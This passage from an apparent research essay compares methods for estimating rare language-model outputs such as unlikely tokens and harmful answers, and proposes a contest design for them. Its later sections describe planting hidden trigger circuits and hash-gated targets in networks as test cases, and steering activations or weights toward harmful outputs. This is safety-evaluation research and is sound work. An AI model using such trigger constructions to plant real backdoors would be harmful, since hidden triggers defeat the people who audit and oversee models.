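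Suppose, for example, that an importance sampler is exactly right for every token above 10⁻⁷ and returns zero for every token below it, and that the tokens are spread evenly over the four orders of magnitude. Its loss would be infinite without the fit, but b turns each zero into about 2·10⁻⁸, a reasonable guess for a token between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. The average loss is then about 0.4, while the best single number for all the tokens would score about 2.4, so the sampler looks very good even though it returns zero for half the tokens.

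The fit also helps QLD, in a different way. A method whose estimates are too high by a factor of 400 on every token has a loss of 5, but setting a to 1/400 corrects every estimate exactly.

With the fit applied, both importance sampling methods had lower losses than QLD, which did better than GLD, and GLD was barely better than the best constant prediction. According to ARC, ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Later accounts have repeated the ranking without mentioning the fit. The post *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, for instance, describes importance sampling as the best-performing method of the earlier work.

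Parulekar and Liu object that the fit assumes knowledge that nobody would have in practice. They are right if the aim is to find out how far a user can trust the number a method returns. But the fitted loss measures how much information the estimates contain about which tokens are rarer and by how much, which is also useful. An engineer choosing between two designs may only need to know which is less likely to fail, and a method whose estimates are always 400 times too high would be fine for that.

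### Why the reversal has no single explanation

Parulekar and Liu dropped the fit and treat QLD as the strongest of the older methods. They also improved QLD's results by correcting a mistake in its published code. QLD looks for the shortest activation vector that makes the model output the target, subject to a list of inequalities. The code should have accepted points that violated these inequalities very slightly, but a misplaced tolerance made it reject points that barely satisfied them.

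So two things changed between the papers, and only two of the four combinations have published results.

| | Original QLD code | Corrected QLD code |
|---|---|---|
| **With the fit** | Importance sampling ahead | No published result |
| **Without the fit** | No published result | QLD ahead |

Dropping the fit would probably be enough by itself to make the importance samplers score worse than QLD. Parulekar and Liu replaced the infinite loss for an estimate of zero with a large finite one. In the version closest to Itakura–Saito, an estimate of zero for a token with probability 10⁻⁷ gives a loss of about 300,000. One such estimate adds more than 1,000 to the average loss over 256 tokens, while QLD's average on the one-layer model was 7.9.

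We can't tell whether Wu and Hilton's ranking would hold with the fit and the corrected code. If the mistake caused most of QLD's deficit, importance sampling was never the best method on this test set, with or without a fit. If the mistake had little effect, both rankings are correct, theirs with the fit and the other without it. QLD takes about 1.3 seconds per token on the two-layer model, so a full rerun at that speed would produce the missing results in two to three hours.

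### Same estimates, opposite winners

A second reversal occurs inside the newer paper, and here the cause is clear. Parulekar and Liu score estimates with what they call the shifted-power Bregman loss. For one token, it is

p^(α−2) · ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p̂ = 0, and α sets the balance between overestimates and underestimates. A further optional setting, γ, gives extra weight to the rarest tokens. If ε is zero, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss exactly, while α = 1.5 gives

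2(√(p/p̂) + √(p̂/p) − 2),

which is the same whether the estimate is too high or too low by a given factor. The table shows how differently the two versions treat the same mistake.

| Error by a factor of | α = 1.5, either direction | α = 2, too high | α = 2, too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 16 | 3.6 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 59 | 5.9 | 992 |

QLD tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS has less of a systematic bias, but its errors vary more from token to token, and some of its estimates are far too low. These are the average losses over the eight distributions:

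| α | Layers | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 2 | 1 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 2 | 4 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS has a lower loss than QLD in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. At α = 2, QLD has the lower loss in all 24. The estimates are the same in both halves of the table.

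Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on how serious each of the two kinds of error is. They recommend setting α = 1.5 and γ = 0 for comparing methods without a particular use in mind, and α between 3 and 6 and γ between 1 and 2 for auditing catastrophic risks. To their credit, they also report settings under which their own method loses.

### Do the winners beat a fixed guess?

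The average losses are also surprisingly high, even for the best methods. Guessing 10⁻⁷ for every token, without looking at the model, would give a lower average loss than GA-AMLS, the best of the real methods, which averaged 17, 51 and 28. All the reference probabilities lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so this guess is never wrong by more than a factor of 100, and its loss on any token at α = 1.5 is at most about 16. If the tokens are spread evenly over the four orders of magnitude, its average loss is about 4.6.

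The same thing happens at α = 2. A method that always answers 10⁻⁵ has a loss of at most 8.2 on any token, and an average loss of 3.7 if the tokens are spread evenly. The actual tokens are more often rare, which would raise the average to a little over 4 for the one-layer model. QLD averaged 7.9, 2,017 and 857.

The methods may still be useful despite this. A fixed guess relies on the target lying between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which the test set guarantees but a user wouldn't know. The averages also depend heavily on a minority of very bad estimates. Still, when either method leads, it isn't because its estimates are close to correct. On many distributions, QLD's loss at α = 2 was about 5, the same as if a method's estimates were 400 times too high on every token.

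Wu and Hilton's design included this comparison automatically. Because the fit could set a to zero and return b, no method could do much worse than a constant, and readers could see how much better it did. Parulekar and Liu dropped the fit, which removed an unrealistic advantage but also removed this baseline, and they did not replace it with a fixed guess.

The finite loss for zeros also has side effects. Parulekar and Liu designed their loss so that the same relative error gives about the same loss at every probability, and they checked this for estimates within a factor of ten of the truth. But at α = 2, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 3,000 for a token with probability 10⁻⁹ and about 30 million for one with probability 10⁻⁵. The averages for ITGIS and MHIS therefore depend mostly on how many zeros they returned, for which tokens, and on the value of ε. When Parulekar and Liu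 varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the importance samplers' losses fell steeply as ε increased. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS stayed ahead of QLD with one and four layers at every ε, and the two remained nearly tied with two layers. At α = 2, QLD stayed ahead for every ε at or above the value they had used.

### The trouble with hexadecimal inputs

The near tie on the two-layer model depends on a single distribution, hex. GA-AMLS averages 51 and QLD 54 when hex is included, but 19 and 52 when it is left out. Leaving out any other distribution changes little. At α = 2, hex contributes about nine-tenths of both methods' averages on that model. The 256 tokens from one distribution are clearly not 256 independent problems, and for predicting how a method will do on a new kind of input, the test set is closer to eight problems than to 6,144.

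Parulekar and Liu confirmed that more repeats would not help. They ran both methods five times on each of 264 tokens. The median standard deviation between runs was never more than 0.10 decades, whereas average errors varied between tokens by 0.6 to 3.1 decades. (A fixed guess at 10⁻⁷ would have a spread of about 1.2 decades for evenly spread tokens.)

To find out why GA-AMLS sometimes underestimates so badly, they took 12 tokens from hex on the two-layer model and counted the estimates that were too low by a factor of at least 1,000. With a normal distribution fitted to the activations, 11 of the 12 estimates were that low. With the heavy-tailed distribution used in the main comparison, one was, and with an even heavier tail, none were. The shape of the fitted distribution clearly matters a great deal, but a difference of one token is no basis for preferring one heavy tail to the other.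 A version that lets extreme values occur together in several coordinates also removed the one remaining failure, but that is no basis for preferring it either.

Parulekar and Liu think a poor fit in the tails is a more likely cause than slow-moving random walks, because the walks accepted about the right share of their steps and their positions lost correlation with their starting points within tens of steps. Neither these checks nor the close agreement between repeated runs can rule out the failure Breitung described for subset simulation, in which the early stages lead all the samples into the wrong region. This failure seems worth testing for in GA-AMLS, because the method relies on falling values of g in 512 dimensions. One way would be to start some samples from activations known to produce the target and see whether the estimate changes.

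### Noise in the reference probabilities

The reference probabilities are Monte Carlo estimates. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears on average about 4.3 times in 2³² samples, so its reference has a relative standard error of 1/√4.3, or 48%. The error is 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 5% at 10⁻⁷.

Noise also affects which tokens get into the test set. A token needs at least five hits to qualify, because five hits correspond to a probability of 1.16·10⁻⁹ and four to 0.93·10⁻⁹. A token whose true probability is 5·10⁻¹⁰ has an expected count of 2.15 and gets five or more hits about 7% of the time. When it does, its recorded probability is at least 2.3 times the true one, and a method that returned the true probability would appear too low by that factor.

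This does not bias the test set much as a whole. The tokens with low counts include some that got in by luck and some more probable ones that were sampled less often than expected. If tokens are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, the two groups balance, and the average true probability of tokens with k hits is exactly k/2³². In Parulekar and Liu's counts for the one-layer model, the rarest tokens are somewhat more numerous than an even spread would give. By a rough calculation, this makes the recorded values about 5% too high at five hits, which is negligible compared with errors of one or two orders of magnitude.

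The random part of the noise is larger, about 0.19 decades at five hits. This is still well below the variation in the methods' errors, so it can't explain the rankings. But at the rare end, the test set couldn't distinguish a method accurate to within a factor of 1.5 from a perfect one. Reducing the random noise at a probability of 10⁻⁹ to 10% would take about 10¹¹ samples, 23 times as many as Wu and Hilton used.

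Parulekar and Liu repeated their comparison using only tokens with at least 20 hits, then only those with at least 50. They also split the tokens by number of hits. Each cell in this table gives the losses at α = 1.5 for QLD, then for GA-AMLS.

| Hits in the reference | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | 139, 18 | 108, 18 | 95, 19 |
| 20 to 49 | 96, 19 | 76, 17 | 72, 16 |
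| 50 to 199 | 73, 16 | 51, 21 | 45, 12 |
| 200 to 1,999 | 34, 21 | 36, 28 | 33, 20 |
| 2,000 or more | 14, 13 | 15, 89 | 10, 31 |

GA-AMLS is far ahead for the rarest tokens, and QLD is ahead for the most common ones on the two larger models. With the rows weighted by token count and everything below 50 hits left out, QLD has a clear lead on the two-layer model (31 against 51), and GA-AMLS is ahead on the others. Parulekar and Liu therefore claim an advantage for their method only for rare events. The row for 50 to 199 hits supports this claim, since its reference values are accurate to within about 14%.

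The filter removes the least reliable references and the rarest tokens at the same time, so a change in the overall ranking after filtering doesn't by itself mean that noise had distorted it. The separate rows are more useful here. They also show that, for rare tokens, always returning zero gets a lower loss than QLD's overestimates, even though the loss is supposed to be symmetric. For tokens with 5 to 19 hits, a method that always returned zero would score between 33 and 67, depending on the token, while QLD scored 95 to 139.

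### What the test set leaves out

Both papers state that the test set is narrow. Its input tokens are independent of each other, unlike the words in a real prompt. According to ARC, ITGIS needs this independence, and it made MHIS much easier to program, so the test problems were chosen partly to suit the methods. QLD and GLD would work with any inputs. Realistic prompts might therefore favour them, or might be harder for all the methods.

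The rare event is a single token, with no randomness in the output. ARC calls this unrealistic, because anyone worried about a particular token could filter it out, while the behaviour people worry about probably involves long outputs or interaction with the outside world. Other researchers have begun to test behaviour closer to this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) concerns harmful answers to fixed requests, and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) includes large modern models in its tests.

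Parulekar and Liu also note that GA-AMLS and QLD both work with activations that may not correspond to any possible input, so part of the probability they estimate may belong to events that can't happen. The paper's evidence all comes from models with one to four layers, and Parulekar and Liu say nobody has tested whether the same pattern of errors would appear in a modern model. They describe safety in real use as a motivation for the work, not as something their experiments have established.

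## How should a test set for rare neural-network outputs be built?

TNO could keep its limit-state functions on a server because participants needed only the value of g. Most methods for estimating rare neural-network outputs also need access to the model's internals. ITGIS and MHIS use its gradients, while QLD and GA-AMLS use its activations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shifts the activations to make harmful answers more common, and Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the model's weights for the same purpose. An organiser therefore has to give the model to anyone who wants to run such a method, and method developers can then study it for as long as they like.

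A few methods need less access to the model. The one in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) needs only completions, the texts that a model generates after a prompt. It cuts a completion off at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to a score. It could run on a hidden model, but a contest that hid its model would exclude nearly all other methods.

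The safeguard proposed for problem generators also works here. Developers finish their methods before a public random number determines the problems. Several features of the design come from published tests, which are named where they come up. The sample sizes, most of the planted cases, and the rule that developers finish their methods before the problems are drawn are proposals based on reasoning, not on experience with a real contest.

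### Freeze the method, then draw the problems

The test would run in four steps:

1. The organiser publishes the rules for drawing models, input distributions and targets, along with some development problems drawn by the same rules.
2. Each developer submits a complete program, including any code that tunes its settings to a new model. The organiser publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each program, so that nobody can change one unnoticed.
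3. A public random number fixes the seed.
4. The organiser draws the problems from the seed, computes the reference probabilities and runs every program.

After the third step, a developer can inspect every weight in the new models but can no longer change the program. Wu and Hilton also froze their methods before the final test, but they had picked the test's distributions themselves.

Drawing models at random is harder than drawing inputs. It is easy only for untrained networks, such as those in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), because the seed can determine their weights directly. For trained models, the organiser could use the seed to choose the depth, width, mix of training text and starting weights, then train the models. This is practical for small models, such as the one Dorman and colleagues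 used, which has eight million parameters and writes simple children's stories.

Nobody will train large models just for a test, so the organiser would have to choose them from a long public list of downloadable models. This gives weaker protection against overfitting, because developers can practise on the listed models, though they won't know which ones the test will use.

A frozen program may crash on an unfamiliar type of model for reasons unrelated to its statistical merits. The development problems should therefore include every type of model that the rules allow.

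### Hold out models as well as inputs

The existing test set holds out some of its distributions but none of its three models. The models differ in depth but share a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, a hidden dimension of 512 and the same training data. If a method is fitted to something the three models have in common, testing on the held-out distributions can't reveal this. For example, the best heavy-tailed distribution for GA-AMLS probably depends on the model as much as on the inputs.

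Holding out only target tokens would be even weaker, because QLD uses the same recorded activations for every target token under a distribution, and a new token changes only the last part of its calculation.

The organiser can learn more by scoring four groups of problems separately: old models with old distributions, old models with new distributions, new models with old distributions, and new models with new distributions. A method that loses its lead whenever the distribution is new was probably tuned to particular inputs, while one that loses its lead only on new models was probably tuned to the old models. The ranking should use only problems in which both the model and the distribution are new.

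### How many problems are enough?

Suppose two methods differ by δ decades in average error, and the difference between them varies from problem to problem with standard deviation σ. To detect the difference with 80% probability in a test at the 5% level, the number of independent problems has to be about

n = (2.8 σ/δ)²,

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (for the 5% level) and 0.84 (for the 80%).

| σ (decades) | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
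|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 196 | 49 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 1,764 | 441 | 71 |

If σ = 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.2 decades takes about 49 problems. But σ may be larger, because a single method's errors on the existing test set varied between tokens by 0.6 to 3.1 decades. The difference between two methods will vary less than this if they tend to fail on the same tokens. If σ is closer to 1.5, an organiser should probably aim to detect a difference of 0.5 decades instead of 0.2.

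These figures are for one pair of methods. Ten methods make 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about two false findings on average. Dividing the 5% by 45 prevents this, but raises the number of problems needed from 49 to about 105.

The formula also requires independent problems, and tokens from one distribution are not independent. If the differences on any two such tokens have correlation ρ, then m tokens are worth only

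m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent problems. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for these methods. If it is 0.3, the 256 tokens that Wu and Hilton drew from each distribution are worth about 3.3. Even an unlimited number of tokens would be worth no more than 1/ρ, which is also 3.3. The table shows what this means for the whole test set, with σ = 0.5.

| Distributions | Tokens from each | Equivalent independent problems | Smallest detectable difference (decades) |
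|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 26 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 16 | 23 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 16 | 145 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 4 | 105 | 0.14 |

With eight distributions, cutting the number of tokens per distribution from 256 to 16 barely reduces the equivalent number of independent problems. Fifty distributions with 16 tokens each have less than half as many tokens as eight with 256, but are equivalent to more than five times as many independent problems. The fifty distributions are the better choice whenever the assumed correlation ρ is above about 0.007.

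Problems that share a model are correlated too. Suppose a tenth of the variance in the differences comes from the model and another fifth from the distribution, so that two tokens from the same distribution and model still have a correlation of 0.3. Each model would then count as at most ten independent problems. The three existing models would count as at most 30, however many distributions each had, and detecting a difference of 0.2 decades would take at least five models. A test set with ten models, five distributions per model and 16 tokens per distribution could detect a difference of about 0.17 decades with 800 problems, compared with about 6,000 in the existing test set.

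### Where can the correct answers come from?

Monte Carlo references take a lot of computation. By a rough count of operations, running the four-layer model in the existing test set on 2³² sampled inputs of 30 tokens would take about ten hours on a processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second. Doing this for 50 pairs of models and distributions would take three weeks on one processor. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ with a 10% error requires 10¹¹ samples per pair, which would take well over a year for all 50.

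An organiser who can't do this should at least use different samples to choose the targets and to score them. The first half of the samples would determine which tokens fall in the right range, and the second half would supply the references. Lucky counts in the first half would then have no effect on the scores.

For small input spaces, the organiser can try every input. Suppose only six input positions vary, and each holds one of 32 equally likely tokens. Running the model on all 32⁶ = 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible inputs gives the exact probability of every target. Putting the six positions last reduces the computation needed. In a standard language model, the calculation for each token doesn't depend on later tokens, so inputs that differ only in their final token can share the calculations for all the others. The whole enumeration then takes about 1.1 billion token calculations,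 compared with roughly 130 billion for 2³² separate inputs of 30 tokens.

The restriction makes the problems less realistic. Inputs in the existing test set are 21 to 34 tokens long, and nearly all of their positions vary. An organiser can restore the length by putting fixed text before the six varying tokens, but the inputs will still vary far less.

Varying more positions also changes how a method could find the rarest targets. With six positions, a target with probability 9.3·10⁻¹⁰ comes from exactly one input. If 30 positions varied in the same way, a target that rare would come from about 10³⁶ inputs. These inputs probably have features in common that a method could learn to recognise, whereas a single input has no shared features to learn.

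If the organiser accepts only targets that at least 100 inputs produce, six positions give exact probabilities down to about 10⁻⁷. Ordinary sampling already does well there, with an error of about 5% from 2³² samples. Seven positions are more useful because they extend the range to 3·10⁻⁹, where the same number of samples would have an error of 28%. The enumeration still takes only about 35 billion token calculations. Such problems would work well as a minority of the test set, with their results reported separately.

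Yang and colleagues found another way to get accurate references. Their main event is a given token appearing anywhere in a random completion. For each completion, they add up the probabilities that the model gave to the token at each step, stopping if the token appears. The expected value of this sum is exactly the probability of the event, so they estimate that probability by averaging the sums over many completions. Suppose a token has a probability of 2·10⁻¹¹ at each of 50 steps. Every completion then contributes about 10⁻⁹, whereas a direct count would find the token about once in a billion completions. The estimated errors for their rarest events were 0.74% for GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and 1.32% for Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). The same completions also provide a reference for every other token in the vocabulary.

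Any entrant could use the same shortcut. Yang and colleagues avoided this by having all the methods estimate probabilities only from whether the event occurred in each completion. An open contest would need a similar rule, and someone would have to check that the submitted code follows it.

### Realistic, rare or verifiable

Yang and colleagues say that constructing events that are at once realistic, rare and verifiable is a research topic in itself. None of the studies so far has used events with all three properties.

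| Study | Rare event | Problems | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | A token is the model's top choice | 8 distributions, 3 models | 2³² samples |
| Wu and colleagues | An output exceeds a threshold | 205 random networks | Large Monte Carlo samples |
| Yang and colleagues | Mainly, a token appears in a completion | Over 300 events, 2 models | Mainly next-token probabilities |
| *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* | A judge model rates an answer harmful | 313 requests, 5 models | 10,000 samples |
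| Dorman and colleagues | A completion has an extreme score | 1 main prompt, 1 model | 4.2 million samples |

The random networks come closest to a proper problem generator. Wu and colleagues normally estimate a network's average output, but for rare events they replaced the last nonlinear step with a test of whether a value exceeds 3. The average output is then the probability that the value exceeds 3. Each seed gives a new network, so the 205 networks are independent draws. Wu and colleagues sorted them by probability into seven groups, each one decade (a factor of ten) wide. The groups average 29 networks, which is enough to detect a difference of 0.26 decades if σ = 0.5.

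The method calculates how the means, variances and higher-order statistics of the activations change from layer to layer, without running any samples through the network. With about as much computation as 5,695 Monte Carlo samples, it estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/5,695 with a relative error below 30%.

However, random networks suit this method, just as flat boundaries suit FORM. Wu and colleagues say that it has good guarantees only for random weights, and they leave trained networks as an open problem. Its advantage over sampling also depends on the network's depth. On the original task of estimating average outputs, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, so an organiser who chose the depth by hand could largely decide which method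 won.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* has the most realistic events, full answers to harmful requests, but they can't be very rare. According to the paper, the prompts needed a non-negligible chance of bad behaviour so that brute force could check the estimates. The paper also leaves out requests for which none of the 10,000 reference samples was harmful. For Olmo-3-7B, one of the five models, only 17.9% of the 313 requests produced a harmful answer in those samples, so this rule removes about 257 requests.

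Leaving them out also biases the remaining reference probabilities upward. A request whose true probability is 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000. If it does, its recorded probability is at least 10⁻⁴, and a method that correctly estimated 10⁻⁵ would appear too low by at least a factor of ten.

In the same paper, another model rewrote 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to trick the target model, and the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. An organiser could draw new prompts this way by taking a public list of requests and letting the seed determine the rewrites. Rewrites of one request should count as a cluster when calculating the sample size, just as tokens from one distribution do.

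Dorman and colleagues estimated how often their story-writing model produces text that is very hard to read or has an unusually high or low probability. They compared their method fairly with direct sampling by giving each the same budget of about 400 million generated tokens per score. But an event with probability 10⁻⁶ occurs only about four times in 4.2 million direct samples, so these samples can't be used to check estimates of much smaller probabilities. When they doubled the length of their random walks, some of the tail estimates changed by nearly 100%.

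Liu and colleagues also estimate how often a full completion gets an extreme score. Their method pauses a batch of completions partway through, sorts them into groups, adds copies in groups with few completions, and thins out the others. Weights on the copies keep each group's total probability unchanged. They prove that the estimate is unbiased however the groups are chosen. A poor choice of groups therefore makes the estimates vary more, possibly with many zeros and an occasional very high value. A test with a single run per problem could easily miss this.

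Similar work on image classifiers came earlier. According to Wu and Hilton, Webb and colleagues (2019) applied adaptive multilevel splitting, a method closely related to subset simulation, to models with continuous inputs. Such problems resemble structural reliability problems more than language-model problems do, so they would be a natural link between the two kinds of test set.

### Hard cases have to be planted

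Drawing test cases at random will not produce every kind of difficulty. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular output, so an importance sampler would return zero. But treating the bits as coin flips gives an easy estimate of that output's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

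The existing test set cannot include a target like this, because it contains only tokens that random sampling has already produced. This selection rule guarantees that a large enough search will succeed, and it excludes the cases that ARC considers most important, so the organiser has to build them.

A weaker version of the hash example would work. The organiser could construct a network that outputs the target whenever the first 30 bits of the hash are zero, which has a probability of 2⁻³⁰, or 9.3·10⁻¹⁰. Units in a network can act as logic gates, so a large enough network can compute a hash. A random search with 65,536 model calls would find a triggering input in only about one run in 16,000. A method that could tell from the weights that the bits behave like coin flips would get the right answer without finding a triggering input. With 2⁵⁰ equally likely inputs, about a million would trigger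 the output, so the reference value of 2⁻³⁰ would be accurate to about 0.1%.

Other planted cases can have exact answers. Take six positions with 32 equally likely tokens each, and give the network two triggers:

- Trigger A is a particular sequence of six tokens. The target's logit rises with every token that matches.
- Trigger B is a particular choice of tokens in the first four positions, starting with a different token from A. It has no effect unless all four match.

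A and B can't occur together, so the probability is exactly 2⁻³⁰ + 2⁻²⁰, or about 9.5·10⁻⁷. Nearly all of it comes from B. A method that follows the rising logit will find only A and estimate the probability as about 9.3·10⁻¹⁰, which is too low by a factor of about 1,000. This is Breitung's objection to subset simulation, applied to language models.

Wu and Hilton illustrate the limits of ITGIS, which chooses each token separately, with a model whose target logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same. An organiser could build another difficult case by extending this to eight positions in four pairs, with the target appearing only if both tokens match in every pair. The probability is again 2⁻²⁰. ITGIS can make matches common only by favouring particular tokens, so it would concentrate on a few of the about a million ways for all four pairs to match.

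The share of planted cases in the test set would be arbitrary, so their results should go in a separate table and not count toward the overall average.

The organiser also has to decide what else the programs should receive. Wu and colleagues think that estimating the behaviour of trained or adversarially chosen networks will probably require access to the training history or the selection process. An organiser who trains the models can easily supply saved copies from different stages of training. The decision is harder for planted cases, because a full description of how the network was built would reveal the answer.

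### What to fix before anyone sees a score

The test set's builders must choose the loss first and tell developers what it is before they freeze their methods, because the best estimate to report depends on it. Suppose a method finds that a probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, the best estimate is the mean, about 5·10⁻⁷. Under Parulekar and Liu's symmetric loss (α = 1.5), it is 10⁻⁷.

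Squared relative error, another common choice, is a poor one here. An estimate of zero has a loss of 1 however rare the event is. Yang and colleagues point out that estimates ten and a hundred times too high have losses of 81 and 9,801. A few extreme overestimates can therefore determine the average, and they may be too rare to appear in the test. Yang and colleagues instead report the error, in orders of magnitude, that 95% of repeated runs stay within. This suits a user who will run the method once and wants to know how wrong the answer might be. It ignores the worst 5% of runs, so the organiser should report those too.

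The organiser needs a rule for scoring estimates of zero, whichever loss they pick. Parulekar and Liu suggest setting their constant ε to a hundredth of the smallest reference probability, divided by the largest error factor that matters. If the smallest probability is 10⁻⁹ and the factor is ten, ε would be 10⁻¹². The organiser should also report the score of a fixed guess as a baseline.

The organiser must also decide how to count computation. A limit on model calls leaves out everything a method does between calls, which is where GA-AMLS spends most of its time. Counting arithmetic operations is better, but Wu and colleagues found that a small fraction of the operations in their method took up most of the running time. The simplest solution is to set the budget in operations and also report the running time.

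The computation limit should also cover preparation. Yang and colleagues include the computation used to train their altered model when they claim an average efficiency gain of over 800 times for token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. Some methods prepare once for many targets, while others start again for each one. Suppose one method needs 1,000 units of computation to prepare and then 1 unit per target, and another needs 50 units per target. With 16 targets per distribution, the second method uses less computation, at 800 units against 1,016. With 256 targets, it uses about ten times as much as the first. Reducing the number of tokens to 16, in line with the sample-size calculation, would put the first method at a disadvantage unless the organiser reports preparation separately.

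Every method, including older baselines, should get the same opportunity to tune on the development problems. Ideally, a baseline's developers would submit it themselves. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Dorman and colleagues' method found no examples of events with probability below about 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the method's reliance on small changes to existing completions, which is plausible, but they were testing a competitor to their own method. Results from a program frozen by Dorman and colleagues would be more convincing.

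Hints need the same treatment as settings. Yang and colleagues' method steers its search with a signal that they supply for each kind of event. For a token event, the signal is the token's own probability, which is about as good a hint as possible. They acknowledge choosing informative signals, and their preliminary experiments suggest that the error grows as the signal matches the event less closely. The organiser should therefore give every program the same hint and include some events for which only a poor hint is available.

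Finally, the organiser should publish a result for every program on every problem drawn. If a program crashes or runs out of time, the organiser should score it as if it had returned an estimate of zero, because otherwise a developer could gain by making the program stop on difficult problems.

The test set should also keep problems with poor references. If the reference sampling produced k hits in N samples, the organiser can score an estimate p̂ against those hits with the loss Np̂ − k ln p̂, without treating k/N as the truth. With no hits, the loss is Np̂, the number of hits that the estimate predicted. For a request that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 samples, an estimate of 0.01 would have a loss of 100, while any estimate below 10⁻⁵ would have a loss under 0.1. The 257 requests for Olmo-3-7B could then have stayed in the comparison, where they would at least have revealed any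 method that greatly overestimated the danger.
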